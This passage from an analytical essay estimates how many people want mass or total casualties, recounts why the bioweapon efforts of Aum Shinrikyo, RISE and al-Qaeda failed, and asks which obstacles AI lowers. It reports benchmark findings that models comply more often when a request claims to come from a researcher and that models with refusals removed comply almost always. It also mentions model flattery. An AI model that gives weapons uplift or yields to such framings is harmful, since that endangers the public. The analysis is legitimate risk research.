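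A further argument is that terrorism databases describe the wrong people. Terrorists use violence as a political tool, so even a small attack has some value to them. Someone who sincerely believes that the world would be better without humans would see a small attack as simply bad, because it hurts people without bringing the goal any nearer. They would do nothing until an attack had a fair chance of succeeding completely. The deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group, the American anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. On this view, that death toll is a poor guide to the future, because the most dangerous people have had no reason to act so far, and some of them will have one as the skill and money needed to start a pandemic fall.

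The argument reveals a real gap in the historical method, and it is the best reason not to treat a record with few attacks as proof of safety. But the record would look the same if such people hardly existed, and Bartkus, who held roughly these beliefs, did not wait. His case alone can't settle the matter, since people who are still waiting would not appear in the record. If the argument is right, investigators should start to find serious preparations by people with no history of smaller violence as the technology gets easier to use. The public record contains no clear example yet.

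### What killers write

The diaries, manifestos and recordings that some mass killers leave are the most direct evidence available of what they wanted. Their great advantage over opinion polls is that the people who left them have shown a willingness to kill. Torres infers from such evidence that the Columbine killers would have destroyed the world, given the chance.

Such writings establish that the wish exists, but they are much less useful for estimating how common it is. Researchers see them only after an attack or an arrest, so they can't tell how many people wrote the same things and never attacked anyone. Many killers leave no writings. Those who do write usually write for readers, as Bartkus did, so a killer who announces a hatred of all humanity may mean it or may only want to frighten people.

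Even a complete archive of such documents would show only what share of known killers wished for extinction. It would leave out people who have the wish but have never hurt anyone, and they are the group whose behaviour a new technology might change.

### What people tell pollsters

Surveys do reach people who have never hurt anyone, and some of the results look alarming.

Psychologists have developed a scale to measure the "need for chaos". One of its statements, quoted in *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity*, is "I think society should be burned to the ground". According to *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, the scale's designers define the need as a desire for a new beginning through the destruction of established structures, and connect it with people who crave status and feel rejected. This differs from omnicidal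 intent, even though agreeing with the statement sounds close to it, because status requires other people. The designers also regard the need as a state of mind that comes and goes with circumstances, so the same person might answer differently a year later.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of attitudes to eternal punishment among adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Of the 3,082 people surveyed, 1,084 met the inclusion criteria. One statement was that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". To guard against careless answers, the analysis counted only people who agreed with this, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the US,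 the UK and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did between 19% and 25% in China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia.

The essay also estimates how many people are ideological fanatics, which it defines as people who combine absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group and acceptance of violence. Its estimate, based mainly on polls about support for religious or political violence, is 500 million to one billion. According to the essay, this figure depends heavily on the threshold for counting someone as a fanatic.

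Neither number measures how many people want to kill everyone. A person who wants the wicked to suffer forever needs them to go on existing, and a fanatic has a chosen people to protect. The essay does document people who want to kill on a massive scale without causing extinction. It attributes 174 million deaths since 1800 to fanatical actors, and almost 80% of those to totalitarian regimes. Until now, people with such views have needed a state to kill that many.

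A more basic problem with using polls to find rare attitudes is that careless answers can outnumber sincere ones. Suppose one person in a million wants humanity dead. A survey of 10,000 people would have about a 1% chance of including even one of them. If 1% of respondents answer at random, and half of those choose "yes", the survey will count 50 people as wanting this when they don't. The estimated rate would be 0.5%, about five thousand times too high. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error without removing this bias.

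Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood (2024) warn in *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents* that people who are not paying attention inflate estimates of fringe views. Research on political violence suggests that this happens in practice. The Polarization Research Lab, which studies political hostility in the US, summarises experiments that asked about particular crimes and separated attentive from inattentive respondents. The experiments put support for political violence at 2.9%, compared with a median estimate of 18.5% from earlier surveys.

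Attentive people can also misread the question. Ohio State University's *Do Americans really support political violence?* describes a survey by a researcher named Ryan in which an AI system asked people to explain their answers. Most of those who had said yes had misunderstood the question, and some took "force" to mean legal pressure. Ryan reported in TribLive that almost 15% had said violence could sometimes be justified, and that many of them were thinking of the American Revolution or the French Resistance. Only about 3% had the United States today in mind. The conversations with the AI may have changed some opinions as well as clarifying them, so the drop due to clarification alone could be smaller.

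Measured support for violence depends partly on how many objectives a survey lists, because each one gives respondents another chance to say yes. In *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,248 American adults and found that 35.6% thought violence usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political objectives. For 2024, they report 26.2% when counting 17 objectives and 32.3% when counting 20. They also defined violence broadly, as any physical force that could cause pain or injury.

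### From an answer to an act

Even if a pollster could remove all that noise, the answers would still be weak evidence of what anyone will do, because agreeing with a statement requires no effort or sacrifice.

Wintemute and colleagues found that between 2% and 3% of American adults, which would be more than five million people, were very or completely willing to commit violence over the government's enforcement of its policies. Yet rosehadshar's figures show an average of about 19 right-wing and left-wing terrorist attacks a year in the US during the 2010s. The survey covers violence that a terrorism database would leave out, such as a punch at a protest, but that difference can't plausibly explain so large a gap. Another paper from the same survey project, *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, found that most people who endorsed political violence were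 unwilling to take part in it. A third, *Public opinion on civil war in the USA as of mid-2024*, lists as a limitation that stated support and stated willingness are imperfect predictors of violence.

Groups that give similar-sounding answers about political violence can have very different rates of attack, so an analyst can't forecast attacks by multiplying the number of sympathisers by a fixed share. Among Northern Irish nationalists who told pollsters they had a lot of sympathy with republican violence, there were about 262 attacks a year for every million people. Among supporters of the US Republican Party who thought political violence was sometimes justified, there were about 0.2, a rate more than a thousand times lower. Pollsters asked the first group about a campaign with an organisation, weapons and a long local history, and the second about a principle. rosehadshar warns against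 comparing the groups directly because the questions and the quality of the data vary so much.

### How wide the range is

Mass-casualty intent is uncommon but well documented. START can name more than 300 people with ideological motives who sought or used CBRN weapons, counting only those identified in public sources. Many of them wanted to kill only a few people or cause fear, so the number who wanted mass casualties is lower, but it is still large enough to show that such people exist.

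Omnicidal intent is far harder to estimate, but the rates of attack above allow a rough calculation. We assume that people who want humanity to end carry out one identifiable attack per decade worldwide, which is about as many as the known cases could support. There would then be about 400 such people if they act on their beliefs as often as the Northern Irish sympathisers did, and nearly 500,000 if they act as rarely as the American ones. That is between one in 20 million and one in 17,000 of the world's eight billion people.

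Both ends of the range could be wrong. The calculation takes its rates from political movements, whose members could at least imagine winning. There are more people with omnicidal intent than it suggests if hopelessness has kept them quieter than members of those movements, and fewer if the few known attackers were exaggerating their intent. The number of people who want a catastrophe, *N* in the earlier formula, is therefore uncertain by a factor of at least a thousand, even without considering how many of them have the skill to cause one.

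## What stopped earlier attempts and how much AI changes

So far, hardly any of the people who want to cause a catastrophe have been able to, so their number matters less. Even groups with money, scientists and years to work have failed to make a weapon that could kill on the scale they wanted. Why they failed matters for judging AI, because a model adds to the danger only if it removes an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped an attempt.

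### Three failed programmes

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Followers donated hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cult recruited scientists from among Japan's best graduates. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to want a catastrophe. He first predicted an apocalypse that the cult would prevent, then one that only its members would survive, and finally one that they ought to hasten. He seems to have taken the last step after Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

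*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the fullest account of the cult's weapons. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project, and his team questioned former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, believes nobody had asked them about the biological programme in any detail before. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons because those had hurt people.

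The cult's biological weapons apparently hurt nobody. In 1990 its members drove trucks around Tokyo and near two American naval bases, spraying what they took to be a deadly toxin. No one fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. One member fell into a vat of the liquid and nearly drowned but showed no symptoms, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Attempts with anthrax in 1993 also failed. But the cult made sarin, a nerve agent, and released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The subway attack killed 13. CNAS puts the deaths from both attacks at 20, with thousands more ill.

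RISE, the American group that hoped to repopulate the Earth, was far smaller. Tucker (1999), in *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism*, describes its members as college students influenced by radical environmentalism and the drug culture of the 1960s. By 1972 they had cultures of eight disease-causing microbes. They first planned to attack the whole world, then narrowed the target to five states around Chicago. Tucker writes that they dropped the plan when the cultures were discovered, and that the two leaders fled to Cuba. *Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism*, a teaching text, reports that police arrested the group before it could attack. Both accounts can be true if the leaders fled after their arrest, and in both the plot ended because it was discovered.

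Al-Qaeda wanted mass casualties rather than extinction, but it is a useful comparison because it had a large organisation and many sympathisers. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen led the US government's effort after 2001 to find out whether the group had weapons of mass destruction. He reports in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* that al-Qaeda's most senior leaders ran the nuclear and anthrax projects themselves and hid them from the lower ranks.

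Al-Qa'ida at first spent little on chemical and biological weapons. *Revisiting al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) cites documents from a computer bought in Kabul that put the programme's budget at $2,000 to $4,000. The programme's first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist, complained about money and failed to obtain what the project needed. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, dismissed him in 2000. His replacement was a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps with a bachelor's degree. He lost his laboratory when American-led forces attacked Afghanistan in October 2001, and Malaysian police arrested him that December.

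### Why they failed

Danzig attributes the failure of Aum's biological programme, when its chemical one succeeded, mainly to a lack of hands-on skill. A trained chemist could follow a recipe using equipment on open sale, but bacteria were harder to work with. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when the study came out. Scholars call this tacit knowledge, an ability that people gain through practice and can't fully put into words. The head of Aum's biological work had trained on viruses and had little experience with bacteria.

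A group can lose such skill because it belongs to particular people. Broekaert and Clarke note in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that the Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had died. At its height the group had some 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, yet its chemical weapons remained crude.

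The anthrax letters of 2001 suggest how much difference skill can make. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US government biological weapons researcher with access to its most secure laboratories, had sent them alone, though some analysts still consider this unproven. If the FBI was right, a single practised insider killed five people with anthrax, which Aum never managed to produce in a harmful form despite all its money. The low death toll is weak evidence about what such a person could do, because Ivins, as far as anyone can tell, was not trying to kill large numbers of people.

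Lack of skill was only one of Aum's problems. Bleek argues that if the cult had solved whichever problem stopped it, any of several others would probably have been enough to make it fail. The difficulty of the task is reassuring, but the cult created many of these problems itself, and a more careful group would not repeat all of its mistakes. Aum's members had short attention spans, were as interested in earthquake machines and space mirrors as in anything that might work, and began mass production without evidence that they had anything dangerous to produce.

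Some of Aum's bungling came from how it was organised. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks themselves, and senior figures even drove the trucks. This kept the secret among people who had already committed crimes together and could not easily leave. But the same people competed for Asahara's favour, and according to CNAS they often exaggerated the progress of their pet projects, so he made decisions based on inflated reports. Al-Qaeda's difficulty was expertise. Pita and Gunaratna point out that a biological weapon takes a team with several kinds of expertise, and that even the American and Soviet state programmes, which had such teams, abandoned some lines of work as failures.

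The need for secrecy made it harder to recruit people and buy supplies. Any specialist a group approaches may refuse or go to the police. When al-Qaeda's Malaysian organiser tried to restart the anthrax project in Indonesia, he approached an associate's relative at a microbiology institute, who would not cooperate. People who joined could also inform on the group. Tucker lists an American anti-government group that FBI informants had penetrated, and the Rajneeshees, a cult in Oregon whose members turned informant as it fell apart. Aum avoided ordinary suppliers because it feared that the police would later trace the purchases, so it had to make do with what it could get.

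The police could disrupt Aum's plots without understanding them. CNAS calls the Japanese authorities "remarkably lax", but also found that their occasional actions made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times. In autumn 1990, police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities on that land. Aum's leaders assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled the facilities. The authorities missed other chances. When neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

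Al-Qaeda, though probably not Aum, may also have held back because it was unwilling to settle for less than another 11 September. Al-Zawahiri called off a planned gas attack on the New York subway for "something better", and Mowatt-Larssen thinks the leadership could easily have carried out small chemical or biological attacks had it wanted to. A group that has not attacked may therefore have been able to, but rejected the attacks within its reach as too small. Mowatt-Larssen also thinks the military campaign after 2001 probably broke up the programme, and the evidence does not settle how much each factor contributed.

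### What AI models will tell a terrorist

In 1999 al-Zawahiri wrote to a colleague that finding a specialist would be the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to a biological weapon, but al-Qaeda's search for one failed. A capable AI model, which most people can afford, can fill part of that role because it has broad knowledge and can answer any number of questions. How much it helps depends on its knowledge of the subject and on whether its safeguards prevent it from answering.

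In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which works to counter terrorists' use of technology, published a pilot benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models' safeguards. The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed, from developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Every prompt asked for help with terrorist activity, and the testers wrote each request in three versions. One stated a wish to do harm, one gave no purpose, and one claimed to come from a researcher.

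About a third of the responses gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they objected to the request but supplied the content anyway, so counting warnings would have made them look safer than they were.

Models complied with 17% of requests that announced a harmful aim and with 42% of those presented as research, although the technical content was identical. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, sees this as a structural weakness. Safety training teaches a model both to help genuine researchers and to refuse terrorists, and these goals conflict here because the model cannot check which of them is asking. A developer could make the model refuse both, which would hinder medicine, policing and research, or could verify who its users are,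 which is possible only for a closed model.

The protection was also uneven. Models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security (keeping a plan hidden), planning with AI agents, and autonomous operations. These last three topics are closer to the organisational problems that troubled Aum and al-Qaeda than to the technical ones. Requests about them are also harder to restrict, since advice on staying private online also helps journalists and abused spouses.

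Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one response on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information, and nine gave instructions accurate enough to act on. Hadley's only specific example of such instructions concerns explosives, which kill many people every year but could not threaten humanity. The figure of nine therefore does not show that any of these models could help with a weapon capable of doing so.

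The pilot has several limits. Each test was a single written question, and the testers didn't try to talk a model out of a refusal. They covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse they had identified. Hadley treats every figure as a lower bound. That is reasonable for the first limit, since a determined user would ask again, but models could be guarded better or worse against the untested kinds of misuse than against the tested ones. The sample also included two models whose refusals someone had already removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model answered the same number of prompts, excluding those two could lower the share of responses giving real assistance from a third to about 28%.

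How the testers graded uplift matters more. For each prompt, they had an AI agent run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded the difference between those results and the model's answer. A weak search would make the model look more useful than it is, and a person with months and a university library would find more than the search did. The grades also assess only the text, not whether anyone could have carried out the instructions or would have failed without them.

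### Real plots that involved AI

Tech Against Terrorism also tracks incidents. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and Hadley links them to more than 70 deaths.

"Linked" can mean several things. The weakest meaning is that an attacker used a chatbot at some point and people later died. A stronger one is that the chatbot made the attack easier or deadlier, and the strongest is that the victims would have lived without it. Only the last two describe uplift, and the total supports only the weakest. Attackers also use maps, telephones and hire cars, but people don't usually say that car rental caused every death in a vehicle attack.

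It is hard to tell how much AI contributed in individual cases. In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency filed charges over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from CSIS, another Washington think tank, mentions a report that the main accused had used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to build a weapon. Even if the report is true, it does not show how much the chatbot contributed and how much the videos did. The Palm Springs bombers also reportedly consulted a chatbot, after years of buying chemicals.

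In other cases the help was emotional. Jaswant Singh Chail regarded a chatbot as his girlfriend and discussed with it a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Police arrested him with a crossbow at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. A test that compares a model's answers with search results would miss this kind of influence. Hadley argues that the influence grows over a long exchange, as the model settles doubts, corrects misunderstandings and makes an isolated person feel that someone takes the project seriously.

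The tracker is also likely to miss cases. Investigators may never learn that an attacker used AI, especially if the model ran on a private computer, and prosecutions become public months or years after the events. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, found some of this hidden use by interviewing 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and members of the Islamic State had come to train them in person. None of that work involved weapons of mass destruction.

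This evidence suggests that AI has become a normal part of how terrorists prepare attacks. Death tolls so far are in line with ordinary terrorism, averaging a little over two per case, and there is no sign yet of the far larger attack that someone trying to kill everyone would need.

### Efficiency or transformation

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security researchers at Coventry University, argued in May 2026 that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They start from the psychologist James Gibson's idea of affordance, which is what something lets a particular user do and so depends on both the thing and the user. They judge a technology by its capability, its availability to terrorists, and its effect.

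AI is cheap and easy to use, which makes it readily available to terrorists, but some researchers are less impressed by its capability. It speeds up propaganda and research on targets, but terrorists were already doing both. The researchers found little evidence that anyone has turned a chatbot's answer into a new method of attack. Terrorists do experiment, but rarely at the frontiers of knowledge, and a chemical or biological weapon still takes a great deal of skill. The researchers think many of the feared uses are based on imagined worst cases rather than on anything terrorists have done.

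Other analysts of terrorism broadly agree. CSIS expects AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, and notes that guns and a few types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Failure can destroy a group, so most groups stay with what works. Broekaert and Clarke describe the Islamic State's early guidance on AI as naive. In June 2025 a magazine published by the group's Afghan branch declared using AI a religious duty for every Muslim, but soon retracted the statement. The magazine's suggested uses for chatbots included coming up with ideas for a modest-fashion business.

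Hadley's July 2026 reply accepted nearly all of this but drew the opposite conclusion. If terrorists choose tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, a powerful open-weight model that runs on a private computer with its refusals removed is close to ideal. No company can see what the user asks or withdraw access. Hadley argued that terrorists' preference for ordinary tools therefore makes the threat worse, because advanced AI is now one of them.

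The reply is convincing about whether terrorists will adopt such models, but less so about what they will gain. The Coventry researchers had already granted that AI is available. Their doubt was about capability, and the attractions of a private model do not resolve it. Every terrorist group could adopt a tool without most attacks changing much. The researchers' argument also has a weakness, because it relies on the uses terrorists have shown so far. Those uses reflect older models and people who were still learning, and Broekaert and Clarke observe that terrorists' first experiments with a technology often go badly before a sudden improvement.

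Both sides are also talking mainly about ordinary terrorists, who can kill more easily with guns. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as died from the anthrax letters. That gives someone who wants publicity or revenge a good reason to avoid biological weapons, but not someone who wants to kill everyone, which no number of guns could do. CSIS makes a related exception for cults and nihilistic individuals, who have no supporters to lose. The difficulty of making and using the weapon is almost the only protection against such actors, so even a modest fall in that difficulty matters more than it would for a conventional group.

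Past alarms are a reason to be careful about predicting such a fall. In June 2003 the US government warned of a high probability that al-Qaeda would attack with weapons of mass destruction within two years, and no such attack came. Warnings can also draw attackers' attention to a weapon. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. But after his own failures, Asahara decided that the Americans had exaggerated the danger to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

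Peter Bergen, an American national security analyst, reviewed this history in September 2026 and judged that earlier fears were largely hype but that the fear of AI combined with modern biology probably is not. One of his reasons is that AI company leaders, rather than politicians, are raising the alarm this time. That is not a strong reason, and experiments are a better guide, because a company also advertises its product by calling it dangerously powerful.

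### From instructions to laboratory work

The early experiments were reassuring. In January 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a red-team study in which small teams played attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams used only the internet, and others also used a language model. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. Those models are now about three years old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

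A similar exercise had a different result in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. People with access to the model scored about two and a half times as high on written plans as people with only the internet, according to the system card, the testing report published with the model. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards because the company could no longer rule out a serious risk.

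In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey dispute the usual view that a lack of tacit knowledge would stop a novice from carrying out even a perfect plan. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemical work to build a bomb. They argue that much of what people call tacit knowledge can be described in words, and that safety assessments are wrong to count on it as a barrier. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

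The argument is right that some laboratory skill can be explained in words. Practical advice, such as how to recognise that something has gone wrong, is often missing from textbooks, and a model can supply it on demand. But the Norwegian worked with chemicals, and Danzig's comparison of Aum's two programmes suggests that living organisms are harder to work with. The dialogues also test the quality of the instructions, not whether a novice could follow them.

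Active Site, a biosecurity research group, did test that in a laboratory trial published in February 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with AI models as well. The participants then attempted real, harmless laboratory tasks resembling steps in virology. Only 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

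This is the most relevant of these experiments, because its participants did physical work. It is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists within a few weeks. It doesn't rule out a doubling of success on individual tasks, and it did not include people who already had some training, whom good advice may help more. The models have improved a great deal since then. In June 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, publicly warned that some systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. But these questions test knowledge, and physical success may not rise as fast as scores do.

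Work on designing molecules and organisms shows a similar gap. In 2022 researchers at an American drug company found that an AI system could propose thousands of highly toxic compounds within hours. The terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin pointed out that many of these would prove impossible to make, unstable or ineffective as weapons. In August 2026 Stanford scientists announced that they had made 16 new viruses that they had designed with AI. None of the viruses was a pathogen, and the scientists hope such viruses will kill harmful bacteria. In this case the designs did become real viruses, but experts made them in a proper laboratory.

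The physical work is also becoming easier, for reasons largely unrelated to chatbots. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this deskilling. As biotechnology matures, tasks that once took years of training become routine, and student teams now do work that until recently only advanced laboratories could do. In *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent Development Capabilities*, Del Castello and Willis (2025) propose tracking this trend by asking experts how mature each of eight technologies is and how far it lowers the barriers for non-state actors. AI and deskilling reinforce each other, since a model's advice is more useful when the remaining work takes less manual skill.

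### Which obstacles AI lowers

AI helps most with the shortage of specialist knowledge. Aum put a virologist in charge of bacteria, and al-Qaeda spent two years looking for a suitable scientist. Someone with a capable model could get competent advice in all the relevant fields at once, and even al-Qaeda's first budget would have covered the cost. The advice would help less with hands-on skill, though it might help a persistent person acquire that skill faster. Danzig was struck that Aum's members "kept coming back to this" after every failure, and better diagnosis of those failures might have made each new attempt more useful.

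The effect on secrecy depends on who controls the model. The man at the Indonesian institute refused to help, and any scientist a plotter approaches might also refuse or call the police. A model whose refusals have been removed will do neither. But if the plotter uses a closed model, the developer may notice, and the records can become evidence. Buying and storing physical materials also remains risky. In 2018, German police arrested a man in Cologne who had produced a poison in his flat. His online purchases and a call to a hotline had drawn attention to him.

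An attacker might use AI in place of some teammates, which would avoid the quarrels and informers that teams bring but also lose those teammates' labour and second opinions. It is uncertain whether a model would have given Asahara more honest reports than his followers did. It would have had no position in the cult to protect, but models can flatter too, as the GPT-4o update showed. CSIS adds that untrained attackers often fail through stress and inexperience, which advice does not fix, and that AI will also help the police find them.

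The dispute over efficiency and transformation looks less sharp when the obstacles are considered separately. Suppose a plot must overcome five independent obstacles, with a one in ten chance at each, so that it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If AI raised the chance to one in two at the two obstacles that are mainly about knowledge, and didn't help with the other three, the plot would succeed once in 4,000 attempts. These figures are invented, and real obstacles are not independent, because a person who overcomes one is more likely than average to overcome the next. But they show how AI could make success 25 times more likely while almost every attempt still failed, as the Coventry researchers would expect. The danger would depend on how many people tried.

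## How the number of people with access changes the risk

The number of people who try to cause a catastrophe depends on how many of those who want one can get the means to cause it. For most of history, nobody had the means. The leaders of the largest nuclear powers have had them since the Cold War, and several writers have worked out what might happen if thousands or millions of other people did too.

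### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Turning the idea into a bomb took several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass. Bostrom thinks secrecy would have failed because other physicists would soon have had the same idea. Governments might have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but probably only after the first few cities had been destroyed. The people who destroyed them would have included nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just wanted to see what would happen.

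Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them. He argues that people's characters and circumstances vary so much that, for almost any act, however self-defeating, some small fraction would choose it. These people pose this danger only if some of them have the means. A technology creates what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability if it is so destructive and so easy to use that these people would be extremely likely to devastate civilisation. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

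The more destructive an act is, the more difficult it can be to carry out and still leave the world vulnerable. Bostrom compares two weapons that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. But if it is a biological weapon, one successful team could kill billions with a single release, and Bostrom expects civilisation to last only a few years in that case.

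Destroying civilisation one city at a time would take hundreds of attackers, though each would need only the intent to cause mass casualties. A single group could kill billions by releasing a pathogen, but far fewer groups would want to. Bostrom gives Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda as examples of groups that might have done so. Aum is a good example, but al-Qaeda is a doubtful one because it wanted a future for Muslims, and a pandemic would not have spared them.

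In the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom that nobody had produced a data series showing small groups becoming more destructive over time. The post quotes Anders Sandberg, who looked for such a trend in 2018 and found no strong one. By one index, an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

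That is a good reason to doubt that the world is moving steadily towards easy nukes, but a weaker reason to rule out a sudden discovery. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet whose air smothers fires and whose sand is magnesium. Its inhabitants would have no reason to fear fire until they understood enough chemistry to start one, which could then burn across the whole planet. Nielsen calls the view that such discoveries are extremely unlikely the Friendly World Hypothesis, in contrast to Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis. Nobody has established either hypothesis, and Bostrom treats his own as an open question.

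### Sotos's model

Bostrom gives no numbers for how long a vulnerable world would last, but John Sotos's *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018) offers a formula. Sotos, a physician, wanted to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, and suggested that civilisations may destroy themselves soon after mastering biotechnology.

The model has two quantities. *E* is the number of actors who each hold a means of ending civilisation, and *P* is the probability that any one of them uses it in a given year. Each actor gets through a year without using it with probability 1 − *P*. If they act independently, all of them do so with probability (1 − *P*)<sup>*E*</sup>, and the chance that civilisation survives *y* years is

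(1 − *P*)<sup>*Ey*</sup>.

Setting this equal to one half and solving for *y* gives the median survival time. When *P* is small, the answer is very close to

0.7 / (*E* × *P*),

where 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded. Doubling the number of people with the means therefore halves the time.

Sotos puts *E* at about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how far it could rise, he imagined that someone had found a way to end civilisation with genetic techniques and asked how many people could exploit it. About 1.56 million names appeared on scientific articles about such techniques from 2008 to 2015, and about 180,000 of them appeared on five or more. The table uses 180,000 for *E* in Sotos's formulas, with two assumed values of *P*. The last column uses his adjustment for yearly growth in the number of actors.

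| Yearly chance that each actor uses the means | Median survival, *E* constant | Median survival, *E* growing by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten million | 39 years | 29 years |
| One in a billion | 3,900 years | 220 years |

Growth in the number of actors makes little difference to the short estimate but a large difference to the long one, because even slow growth multiplies that number many times over centuries. A median also doesn't show how early the danger begins. In the 39-year case, the chance that civilisation has already ended reaches 1% after about seven months and 5% after about three years.

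Sotos also describes a future in which hospitals employ a million people who routinely engineer viruses to treat cancer. If each had a one in a billion chance per year of ending civilisation, the total risk would reach 1% in ten years. He doubts that human nature allows a lower rate per person.

### Testing the assumptions

Neither value of *P* in the table comes from data. The earlier estimate of how many people want humanity to end assumed one identifiable attack per decade among eight billion people. That is about one in 80 billion per person per year, which with 180,000 actors would give a median of about 300,000 years. This is surely too long, since people who lack the means rarely try, and Sotos's *P* also covers accidents and incompetence. But the model's result depends mostly on *P*, which has to be guessed because nobody can measure how often people would use such a means until they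 have it.

Sotos assumes that every use succeeds. The programmes of Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda suggest otherwise, although Sotos could reply that neither group belonged in *E*, which covers only actors who can both make the weapon and deliver it. If one use in 100 worked, the median would rise from 39 years to 3,900. The model also leaves out the effects of failed attempts. A failure that killed thousands might frighten governments into controlling the technology, or inspire imitators. Bostrom expects imitation after a first successful attack, because everyone would then know that it could be done.

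Treating attempts as independent is also a simplification, since potential attackers read the same news and may share an ideology. If attempts cluster, the risk is lower than the formula gives for the same average number of attempts, because only the first success matters. For example, ten attempts in one year of a century leave the other 99 years without any, while evenly spread attempts would come once a decade.

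*P* is also unlikely to stay constant. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more wars outside the great-power rivalries would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. It rates AI-assisted planning as likely to raise both the frequency of attempted attacks and their success rate. *E* could rise or fall. An effective defence against the technology would bring it to zero, but Sotos expects new forms of attack to keep replacing old ones, much as hackers move on to new software flaws.

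The count of 180,000 authors is the weakest part of the estimate. Some of them contributed only statistics or supervision, and Sotos concedes that far fewer people were engineering organisms. The number is therefore much too high as a measure of how many people have the capability now. It could still be too low as a forecast, because it leaves out anyone who has never published but could do the work with help from AI.

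### When people differ

Sotos calls his survival times a best case. Any spread in *P* around the same average, he argues, would make them shorter.

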